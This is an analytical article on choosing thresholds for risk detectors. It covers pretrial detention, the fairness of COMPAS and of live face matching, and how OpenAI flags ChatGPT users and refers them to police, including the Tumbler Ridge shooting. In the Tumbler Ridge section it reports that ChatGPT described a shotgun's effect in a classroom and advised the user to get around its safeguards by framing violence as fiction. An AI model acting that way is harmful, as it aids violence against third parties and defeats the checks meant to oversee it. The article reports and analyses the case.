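Developers sometimes build the costs into training instead, by changing the mix of examples or giving some errors more weight. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how much to change the proportion of harmless examples so that an ordinary learning method would make cost-sensitive decisions. But Elkan also argued that such changes have little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out that a model trained with the costs built in also needs retraining whenever they change. With a separate threshold, a police authority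 or a court can change the cost ratio itself, and everyone can see the change.

### Who decides how bad each error is?

None of these formulas sets the relative weight of the two errors, and people give very different answers. Jellema describes a 2011 survey by Scurich and John about restraining patients in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient judged one unnecessary restraint to be as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median psychiatrist judged one such failure to be as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. Under the errors-only formula, the patients' answer allows restraint only when the probability that someone needs it is above 99.3%, while the psychiatrists' answer allows it above 12.5%. Averaging the two would satisfy neither group. Former patients know what unnecessary restraint feels like, and staff are among the people a violent patient may hurt.

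Many legal writers start from the English jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi collected similar ratios from courts across the United States and urged judges to turn them into numerical standards for juries. If Blackstone's ratio means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%.

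DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that this standard need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, because the mix of errors also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent. The same is true of detectors. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the strong detector makes about 500 false alarms per miss and the weak one makes 26. So an agency can't infer the values behind its threshold from its error counts.

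#### Trading jail time against crime

In 1977, the psychologist John Monahan reversed Blackstone's ratio for preventive detention, suggesting it might be better for ten harmless people to spend three days in hospital than for one dangerous person to go free and kill. Jellema applies this ratio to a hypothetical law that would commit repeat violent offenders for up to two years. The resulting threshold is about 10%, which Jellema considers far too low. When Jellema instead treats a wrongful commitment as 0.7 times as bad as a missed offender, the threshold rises to 52%.

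This looks like adjusting the inputs until the answer is acceptable, and Jellema openly defends going back and forth between inputs and answer. But there was also an independent reason for the change, because a cost ratio taken from one action and one harm can't simply be applied to another. Monahan was comparing three days in hospital with a murder, while the imaginary law allows two years of confinement to prevent violence that may be much less serious.

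In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked people to imagine themselves as both prisoner and victim, and to say how much time in jail would be as bad as a given crime. The median respondent equated one day in jail with a burglary, three days with a robbery and a month with an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

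Stevenson and Mayson also hold that the law doesn't allow a court to discount the harm to a detainee who hasn't been convicted. The threshold is therefore D ÷ K, and a month in jail is worthwhile only if it prevents, on average, at least one aggravated assault or something equally bad. In the validation study they cite, defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of re-arrest for violence within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one offence. To justify that, the average offence would have to be 40 times as bad as a month in jail. Some killings might be that bad, but a violence flag also covers many lesser crimes.

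Survey answers about hypothetical choices are a weak basis for a detention law, and this survey left out harm to families, neighbours and the state, which Stevenson and Mayson expect from both detention and crime. Even if respondents had exaggerated the harm of jail tenfold, the highest-risk group would reach only a quarter of the threshold for aggravated assault.

Mayson (2018) argued in *Dangerous Defendants* that there is no clear constitutional, moral or practical difference between a defendant and anyone else who is equally dangerous, so the same risk standard should apply to both. This argument is a useful test of a proposed threshold, because someone who would detain a defendant at a risk of 11% should also be willing to detain a neighbour with no charges at the same risk, or explain why the charge justifies different treatment. Answering that the defendant is probably guilty would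 treat detention as punishment before trial.

#### Asking judges, jurors and the public for a number

Monahan and Silver (2003), in *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, asked 26 American judges how likely violence must be before they would order a short-term commitment. As a group, the judges chose 26%, which implies that a missed violent patient is about three times as bad as a needless commitment. But the judges had to choose among five risk classes, so 26% was the nearest available option. Individual answers ranged from 1% to 56%.

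Jurors accepted even lower figures. In *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues questioned 153 real jurors after their verdicts. For 81.7% of them, a 15% chance of reoffending was enough to count as "likely". The law set no numerical threshold for the word, and most jurors read it in a way that allows commitment when the person will probably not reoffend.

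The public is divided too. *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?* (Mossman and Hart, 1993) reports pilot studies in which most people would rather spend three days in a psychiatric hospital than be attacked by someone with a knife, but a substantial minority preferred the attack. Mossman and Hart concluded that respondents implicitly favoured strict standards for commitment, under which many potentially violent people would go free.

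Since no survey is likely to produce a consensus, somebody has to choose a ratio and defend it. Often the developer makes this choice unseen. Jellema cites HART, a British police risk tool whose makers treated underestimating a person's risk as worse than overestimating it. An officer who sees only "high risk" can't tell that the tool was designed this way. The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail* argues that the law should specify what probability of what harm, over what period, justifies detention, and should rule out detention where a milder measure would reduce the risk enough. The legislature's choice would still be contested, but voters and defendants could see it and object.

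### Does an enormous harm justify any number of false alarms?

People who want a very low threshold often argue that preventing one massacre would outweigh any number of mistaken flags. The formula partly supports this, since the threshold approaches zero as a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm. If a killing takes 40 years from the victim and a bag search takes ten minutes, a miss is about 2.1 million times as bad as a false alarm, counting only time. At that ratio, the detector in the city should flag about 61% of all residents for a search.

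At such ratios, though, the detector hardly matters. The odds against a threat in this city are about 10,000 to 1, so if missing a threat is more than about 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, flagging everyone does less harm than flagging nobody, however bad the detector is. The argument therefore supports briefly checking everybody, as airports do, much more than it supports using software to single people out.

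The cost ratio also falls sharply when the action is harsher. Forty years is 480 months, so if the response to a flag is a month in jail, the ratio is 480. The best threshold would still jail about 6,000 innocent people to catch 69 killers, and the benefits would outweigh the harms if a month in jail prevented each killing instead of delaying it. But this policy would detain people with a 0.2% chance of killing someone, when Jellema found even a 10% chance of serious violence too low. Anyone who rejects the policy believes there are limits on what the state may do to innocent people for the benefit of others, and a larger estimate of the harm doesn't remove those limits. Stevenson and Mayson likewise hold that, as a minimum condition, detention must prevent more harm than it inflicts.

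Extra false alarms can also cause misses. With the threshold at 1.5, the city gets about 66,900 alerts. If analysts can read only 500 and pick them at random, they will find, on average, fewer than one of the 100 threats. The 500 highest scores would have included 38. Ranking the alerts by score would avoid this loss, but then the analysts would never reach the extra flags that the lower threshold added.

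False alarms can also do grave harm. *Taming Dangerousness* (Baughman, 2023) argues that disregard for the liberty of people awaiting trial has made crime more likely. If one false alarm in 50,000 ends with the death of an innocent person, missing a killer who has one victim can't be more than 50,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Using a ratio of 50,000 in the city would mean flagging about 170,000 innocent people, three or four of whom would die.

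## Check whether one threshold treats groups alike

A threshold can balance misses against false alarms for a whole population even when most of the false alarms fall on one group. Suppose a detector applies the same threshold to several groups. In the first group, the base rate is 2%, d′ is 2, and the threshold lies midway between the humps. Each of the other groups differs from the first in one respect.

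| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 84% | 16% | 10% |
| Base rate of 4% | 84% | 16% | 18% |
| Harmless people score half a standard deviation higher | 84% | 31% | 5% |
| Lower discriminability (d′ of 1) | 69% | 31% | 4% |

The threshold here applies to the raw score, so a higher base rate changes only the precision. If the software first turns the score into a probability that includes each group's base rate and then applies a single probability threshold, it flags members of the group with the higher base rate on less evidence, and that group's false-alarm rate rises too. The last two groups have the same false-alarm rate, so an auditor also needs their hit rates to find the cause.

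### Equal precision means unequal false alarms

Solving Bayes' rule for the false-alarm rate gives

false-alarm rate = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × hit rate

where π is the group's base rate. Suppose two groups have base rates of 2% and 4%, and a tool has a hit rate of 70% and a precision of 20% in both. The false-alarm rate is then 0.0204 × 4 × 0.7 = 5.7% in the first group and 0.0417 × 4 × 0.7 = 11.7% in the second. With 10,000 people in each group, the tool wrongly flags 560 harmless people in the first and 1,120 in the second. A flag is equally likely to be right in either group, but a harmless member of the second is twice as likely to get one. If the false-alarm rate were 5.7% in both groups and the hit rate stayed at 70%, precision would be 20% in the first group and 34% in the second.

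*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. At those base rates, equal precision and equal hit rates would make the false-alarm rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also caught a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

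A judge looking at a flag needs to know its precision, while a harmless person has more reason to care about the false-alarm rate. Chouldechova shows that if every flag adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty on harmless people differs between groups by the fixed penalty times the difference in false-alarm rates. If each flag in the example led to 30 days in jail, harmless people in the first group would serve 1.7 days on average, and those in the second would serve 3.5.

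However, unequal false-alarm rates don't prove that a tool treats similar people differently. Suppose police also screened 10,000 harmless people from the second group who all scored far below the threshold. The group's false-alarm rate would fall to 5.7%, matching the first group's, but the same 1,120 people would still be falsely flagged. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call the false-alarm rate's dependence on a group's mix of risks *infra-marginality*. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against using equal false-alarm rates to measure fairness. On its account, unfairness arises when scores overstate one group's risk, or when a threshold gives too little weight to the harm that false flags do to that group.

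Calibration also doesn't guarantee that one threshold treats groups alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants only by neighbourhood. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated and still lead it to reject creditworthy people who live in high-risk neighbourhoods. A violence score that relied on a defendant's postcode would have the same fault.

### Heavier policing makes flags less precise

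A tool can also be less precise for a group whose members are no more dangerous than anyone else. Many pretrial tools add up recorded risk factors, such as earlier arrests and pending charges. Where police patrol more heavily, they record more of these factors among people who will never commit a violent offence, so more of these people cross the threshold. Pollanen calls the result the Surveillance Ceiling and illustrates it with a tool that counts ten yes/no risk factors.

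| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless people with a given risk factor | 15% | 35% |
| Hit rate | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Precision at a base rate of 3% | 64% | 11% |

The six-fold difference in precision depends on the assumptions that both groups offend at the same rate, that the tool only counts factors, and that dangerous people have the same number of recorded factors in both groups. But heavier policing would probably add to the records of dangerous people too. When Pollanen raises the share of dangerous people with a given factor from 68% to 75% in the more policed group, the hit rate in that group rises to about 72%, and the difference in precision narrows to about five-fold.

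Pollanen proves that in this model the more policed group has the lower likelihood ratio at every threshold, so its highest possible precision is also lower. But the table's 11% is the precision at one threshold, not the maximum. The ten factors are moderately correlated in the table, but if they were independent, flagging only people with all ten would give the more policed group a precision of 96% and miss 98% of the dangerous people.

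The evidence from real defendants is weaker than the proof. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as White defendants, and their false-alarm rate for violence was 2.9 times as high (14.2% versus 4.9%). The model predicts a pattern like this, but so does Chouldechova's identity if the groups' base rates differ. Pollanen presents the figures as an illustration, not as proof that surveillance caused the difference.

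The effect can be much larger in systems that count many small coincidences. Pollanen's example has 1,000 indicators and a threshold of 15 matches. If closer surveillance doubled one group's average number of chance matches, an innocent member of that group would become about 370 times as likely to be flagged.

### Laboratory tests of live face matching

Face-matching software can give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group, so harmless people from that group score higher. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested two algorithms for this. In the summer of 2022, about 400 recruits of known age, sex and ethnicity walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, most of them about ten times. The laboratory later compared the video with roughly 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

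Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reported results for NEC's NeoFace, the software the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. At a threshold of 0.56, it falsely matched 22 Black recruits, 8 Asian recruits and 3 White recruits, although White recruits made 45% of the walks. At 0.60 it falsely matched 4 Black recruits, 2 Asian recruits and no White recruits, and at 0.64 it made no false matches. The hit rate fell from 94% to 79% over the same range. The imbalance was statistically significant at the lowest thresholds but not at 0.60 or above, and Mansfield recommended staying at 0.60 or higher.

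The make-up of the watchlist matters too. For a list of 10,000 modelled on London arrests, Mansfield estimated that at a threshold of 0.56 the software would falsely match about one Black woman in 920 and one White man in 5,800. For a list of 1,000 modelled on South Wales arrests, White men had the highest estimated rate, at one in 32,000. These estimates come from very few false matches, but they suggest that results from one police force's list may not hold for another's.

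The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same video to repeat the test on the algorithm that Essex Police uses.

| Threshold | Hit rate, all recruits | False-alarm rate: Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 3.27% | 6.98% | 0.30% |
| 45 | 94% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0 |
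| 55 | 89% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0 |
| 60 | 87% | 0 | 0.18% | 0 |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are for the list of 180,000, and the laboratory expects them to be a tenth as high for a list of 18,000. At the threshold of 40, where there are enough errors to compare, the bell-curve formulas give a d′ of 4.3 for White recruits and 3.4 for Black recruits. False matches scored about 1.3 standard deviations higher for Black recruits than for White recruits, while correct matches scored only about 0.4 higher, so the difference in d′ comes mostly from the scores of people who are not on the list. The pattern is similar in the national police database, where false positive rates at a lower setting were at least 100 times as high for Asian and Black people as for White people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

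#### Does the difference disappear at 55?

The difference in false alert rates between ethnic groups is statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below, but not at 55. However, only three recruits, one Asian and two Black, produced all seven false alerts at 55, and the laboratory acknowledges that this is too few to reveal a difference. The estimated rate for Black women was 0.83%, with a standard error just as large. On a list of 18,000, their rate would be about one in 1,200, compared with one in 5,700 for all recruits. British police guidance suggests a rate below one in 1,000, and the test was too small to confirm that the rate for Black women is within that limit.

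The absence of false matches at 63 does not rule out a difference between groups. The test included 111 Black recruits, and repeated walks by the same person are not independent. By the rule of three, up to 2.7% of Black people might set off a false match on the large list, or about one in 370 on a list of 18,000. The low count of false alerts in the Met's live use in London is better evidence that such errors are rare with NEC's software, but it is weak evidence about Corsight's.

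*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, describes a field test in which University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past Essex Police's cameras in Chelmsford. The system was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black actors than actors from other groups. False matches were rare, but four of the six people falsely matched were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. If everyone had been equally likely to be falsely matched, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

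According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the system identified 50.7% of the listed actors overall at a threshold of 55. The hit rate in the laboratory's test was 89%, so hit rates depend on conditions as well as software. The same article reports that Essex Police had earlier planned a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts even across groups, a figure taken from the tests of NEC's algorithm. A threshold that works for one algorithm can't be applied to another, because each has its own scale of scores.

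Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge results. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence that the algorithm falsely identifies people disproportionately. That claim is hard to reconcile with the four false matches out of six in Chelmsford, or with the laboratory's results at 50 and below. The official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, reports no significant differences at 55 and 63 but omits the significant difference at 50.

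### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold for everyone. Fewer people are then harmed, but the ratio between the groups' false-alarm rates can grow. Suppose harmless people in one group score half a standard deviation higher on average than those in the other. Raising the threshold from one to three standard deviations above the lower-scoring group's harmless average cuts the difference in false-alarm rates from 15 percentage points to 0.5, but raises the ratio from about 2 to about 4.6. A police force should therefore report how many people it falsely flags in each group, not only whether the ratio is significant.

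A higher threshold also misses more people on the list. The police chief scientific adviser told Essex Police that the results did not support going above 55, because the system would miss offenders who threaten the public. The adviser also considered 51, which would have raised the hit rate by 1.7 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 0.23 points, but concluded that the gain was not necessarily worth it, and Essex Police chose 55. The 0.23 figure appears to apply to the list of 180,000. If the list had 18,000 entries and one passer-by in 1,000 were on it, moving from 55 to 51 would add about 2 correct alerts and 23 false ones per 100,000 faces.

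#### Separate thresholds for each group

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proved that the best way to equalise false-alarm rates in pretrial detention is generally to set a separate risk threshold for each group. A court might detain White defendants at a 10% risk of violence but Black defendants only at 20%. Some defendants would then go to jail while others with a higher risk went free. If the only aim is to prevent as much violence as possible for a given cost of detention, the best rule is one risk threshold for everyone.

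In the example with base rates of 2% and 4%, suppose the tool's threshold for the second group is raised until the false-alarm rate falls from 11.7% to 5.7%. Under the bell-curve model, that group's hit rate falls from 70% to about 55%. Out of 10,000 people in that group, the tool then flags 571 fewer harmless people and misses about 58 more threats. The higher threshold is worthwhile if a miss is less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

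*Fairness in machine learning* also allows group-specific thresholds when the same error does more harm to members of one group. The threshold should then reflect that difference, whatever the groups' base rates. Anyone who proposes such a threshold would need evidence of the extra harm. Separate thresholds are hard to apply to a crowd, because face-matching software would first have to guess each passer-by's ethnicity.

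#### Better data

Better data can improve precision without moving a threshold. Essex Police told the Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in the county, that poor-quality watchlist pictures were the main cause of its false matches. The supplier then changed the system to reject low-resolution pictures, but this means the cameras can't find a missing or wanted person whose only picture is low-resolution. Deployments resumed in April 2026, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company figure of no false matches in 353,000 faces. That suggests a low overall false-match rate but can't show how errors would divide between groups.

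For risk scores, Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting outcomes that policing distorts less. For example, among people who commit the same minor drug offence, police arrest Black and White people at different rates, but researchers believe that arrests for violence are less affected. Arrests for violence are rarer, though, so the developer has fewer cases to learn from. Pollanen warns against trying to solve the problem by collecting more intrusive data about defendants.

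### May group membership enter the prior?

A probability threshold uses group membership as evidence if the probabilities include each group's base rate. The alternative is to leave membership out and apply one threshold to the raw scores. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people have base rates of 2% and 4%, and d′ is 2 in both. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold is 10%.

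| Rule | False-alarm rate, 2% group | False-alarm rate, 4% group | Threats missed, of 600 | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use each group's base rate | 3.2% | 6.8% | 210 | 970 |
| Use the overall base rate of 3% for everyone | 5.1% | 5.1% | 216 | 981 |

Using the groups' own base rates lowers the total harm from errors by about 2%. It also makes harmless members of the second group twice as likely as harmless members of the first to be flagged.

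Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for including group membership where it improves the risk estimate. Women are less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk and can lead judges to treat them too harshly. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women. The principle is that people with the same risk should get the same treatment, and leaving out relevant facts makes risk estimates worse.

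The opposing case is partly moral, since nobody chooses their group. It also has a formal version, which Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, set out for people who decide whether to commit a crime. Let the crime bring a reward ρ, staying innocent bring ω, and punishment cost κ. Someone who commits the crime can expect ρ − κ × hit rate, and someone who stays innocent can expect ω − κ × false-alarm rate. Crime is then the better choice when

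ρ − ω > κ × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the two rates. The score threshold that maximises this difference doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is the same for every group, even if their opportunities for honest work differ. Using a group's base rate to set its threshold moves it away from this value and weakens the incentive to stay innocent.

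This result assumes that evidence is equally informative about every group, which is not true in Pollanen's model of heavy policing. It also assumes that the court's only aim is to minimise crime. With a d′ of 2, the court would punish 16% of innocent people at the threshold that best deters crime, however rare the crime was. The model behind the result concerns evidence of a crime that someone has already chosen to commit. A score based on age and old arrests changes little with what a person does now, and an attacker who expects to die may not care about punishment.

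Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that under American constitutional law, courts give extra scrutiny to any government decision based explicitly on race or sex, but allow limited uses of these traits that serve a compelling public interest.

Using race has the further problem that its base rates come from records distorted by uneven policing. If both groups in the table had a true base rate of 3%, but uneven policing made the recorded rates 2% and 4%, using the recorded rates would raise the total harm from errors by about 2% instead of lowering it. An agency that wants to use race therefore needs evidence, independent of arrest records, that the difference in base rates is real.

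## Decide what each flag may set off: review, ban or report to police

The harm of a false alarm depends on what follows the flag. A chatbot company can have an employee read the conversation, close the account or report the user to the police. A harmless user may never notice that an employee read the conversation, but a police report could bring officers to their door. A single threshold would be either too high for employee review or too low for police reports, so each action needs its own.

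An action does more good than harm on average when the probability that the user is a real threat exceeds H ÷ (H + B), where H is the harm it does to a harmless user and B is the net good it does when the user is a real threat. The figures in the table are invented, with the harm of one needless reading set at 1.

| Action | H | B | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee reads the conversation | 1 | 5,000 | 0.02% |
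| The company bans the user | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| The company reports the user to the police | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

Reading a flagged conversation prevents harm only through the later steps it makes possible. A ban does little good because the user can open another account, switch to another chatbot or attack without using one. In the city of a million people, where one flag in 102 is right, a flag easily justifies reading the conversation but is much too weak to justify a ban or a report to police.

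Gentler actions can have low thresholds too. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on seriously harming another person. A novelist flagged by mistake can start another chat. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way.

### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence:

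1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag an account or a conversation.
2. A trained employee reads the flagged material in context, including earlier behaviour, and then dismisses it, finds a breach of the rules or escalates it.
3. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI closes the account and may close the user's other accounts. The user can appeal.
4. In the few cases that suggest serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases.
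5. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

A ban depends on whether the user broke the rules, which someone can check by reading the conversation, while a referral depends on a prediction about what the user will do. A ban can therefore be correct even if the user is harmless, so OpenAI can't use the number of correct bans to estimate how many referrals are right. A mistaken referral is also harder to correct than a mistaken ban, because a successful appeal restores an account but OpenAI can't take a conversation back from the police.

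### What a second look gains

In the city example, the software produces 99 true flags and 9,999 false ones. Suppose a reviewer then judges every flag, also with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and makes errors that are independent of the software's. The reviewer confirms 98 of the true flags and 100 of the false ones. Precision rises from 1% to almost 50%, but the reviewer misses one more threat. A third judge with the same rates, again independent, would leave 97 true flags and one false one.

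Review can only remove flags, so it can't recover a threat that the software missed, and each stage misses more threats. If three independent stages each caught 84% of the threats that reached them, together they would catch 59% of all threats.

The large gain in precision depends on the reviewer's errors being independent of the software's, which is hard to achieve when both read the same words. A realistic murder scene in a draft novel may fool both. The table shows what happens if some false flags are certain to fool the reviewer too, or if the reviewer is tired.

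| Reviewer | True flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the software | 98 | 100 | just under 50% |
| Certain to be fooled by 1% of the false flags | 98 | 199 | 33% |
| Certain to be fooled by 10% of the false flags | 98 | 1,090 | 8% |
| Tired (70% hit rate, 10% false-alarm rate) | 69 | 1,000 | 6% |

With the invented costs above, the first two reviewers' confirmed flags would on average justify a report to the police, while the last two reviewers' would justify only a ban. If a company assumes its reviewers are independent but they share a tenth of the software's mistakes, it would expect to report one harmless person for every real threat and would actually report about 11.

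*Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention that follows a long run of false alerts. The city's reviewers would see 101 false flags for every true one. At ten minutes each, the 10,098 flags would take one person 42 working weeks of 40 hours. Someone who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99% of the time, so a reviewer's overall accuracy would not reveal alert fatigue. Tired reviewers may dismiss real threats or pass doubtful cases upward to clear the queue. People also tend to change how much evidence they demand when threats are rare.

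Reviewers need fewer flags and different evidence to address both problems. A stricter automated threshold gives them more time per case, though it misses more threats. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as messages the user sent to the intended victim, can expose a mistake that reviewers would repeat if they reread the same chat.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT conversations of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, several times, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026). The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* reports that about a dozen employees reviewed them. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* recounts that some of these employees thought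 the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police.

OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police, because it found no "credible and imminent planning", then its test for a referral. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, five of them students at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, only after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

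Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, then wrote to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. The company could now see a risk of imminent violence even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June under the new criteria. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact point and to check the thresholds in its automated systems periodically.

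O'Leary says some of the work on the criteria took place "several months" before the letter, so it probably began before the attack. Loosening a threshold affects old cases only if someone reviews them again, so a company that changes its criteria should recheck the accounts it has already banned but not reported.

More details of the conversations emerged in September. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) relays a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised the user to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If the June reviewers saw those exchanges, they may have misapplied the test. If they didn't, the software or the review failed to get the strongest evidence to the people making the decision. Changing the referral threshold wouldn't fix either problem.

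#### What one known miss can show

Any threshold above zero will miss some threats, so a single miss doesn't show that the threshold was too high. To judge that, OpenAI would need to know how many other users it had banned on similar evidence and what they went on to do. If only this user killed anybody, referring them all would have meant 19 needless reports if there were 20 such users, and 999 if there were 1,000. OpenAI has not published the number of such users.

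Even with that number, one attack is very little data. One killer among 1,000 similar users is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The case is also one of the few whose outcome became public. Users who wrote equally alarming things and hurt nobody attracted no attention.

No one knows whether a report to police would have prevented the attack. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent it. But police would have needed grounds to act on conversations from more than seven months before the shooting. Giansante notes that investigators were also examining mental health support and the weapons in the attacker's home.

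The case is stronger evidence against the wording of the test. "Imminent" excludes someone who will attack in eight months, so the reviewers could have applied the test correctly and still missed a future killer. One case is enough to show this, however rare such users are. The second account also shows that OpenAI's method for keeping out banned users could fail.

OpenAI's assurance that the new criteria would catch this user is weak evidence that they are better, because reporting every flagged user would catch this one too. The missing figure is how many more harmless people OpenAI would report under the looser criteria.

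### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made "over 200" referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company didn't say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests, how the total compared with earlier quarters, or how many users and conversations they came from (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week in February, which makes roughly one referral in the quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users. Suppose one user in 100,000 kills somebody each year. That would be 2,250 killers in a quarter, and even if every referral were right, 200 referrals could have identified at most 9% of them. Most killers may never mention their plans to a chatbot, so the low share is not necessarily a fault.

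The count doesn't measure precision. Two hundred referrals could include 150 people who were about to attack somebody, or only two. OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to news reports of two cases. In one, the authorities held a Brazilian farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August. He must have been arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI referred him before the third quarter began, and his case isn't one of the 200.

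OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, in January–June 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, some 300 times the number of referrals for violence. US law requires companies to report child exploitation material once they know of it, and reports go first to NCMEC, which passes them to the police. The material itself is usually the offence, so a reviewer can often confirm a flag by looking at it, while a violence referral depends on a prediction of something that may never happen. Given these differences, the two figures don't show that OpenAI is more careful about one danger than the other.

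OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not listed the figures it will contain. To let outsiders judge the thresholds, the report would need to give the number of users flagged, reviewed, banned and referred to police, and what police found in each referred case. It would also need to cover what later happened with users OpenAI banned but did not refer, because those are the people it would refer under a lower threshold. Police may be unable to disclose some outcomes, but even the share of referrals they closed without action would help.

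### Known cases and their outcomes

In the Brazilian case, the farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer was released on the condition that he stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, investigators can't tell whether ChatGPT had invited him to write fiction or encouraged a plan.

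In another case, a man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in the car park of her gym with a gun. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the conversations to the local sheriff about six days before his arrest, according to AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). Detectives compared the conversations with text messages he had sent to the woman. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, the first two with an electronic monitor. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none.

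The text messages strengthened this referral much more than a second reading of the chat could have, because they came from outside the conversation and showed that he was still contacting a woman who had tried to block him. The guilty plea confirms that he committed offences, but nobody can know whether he would have killed her.

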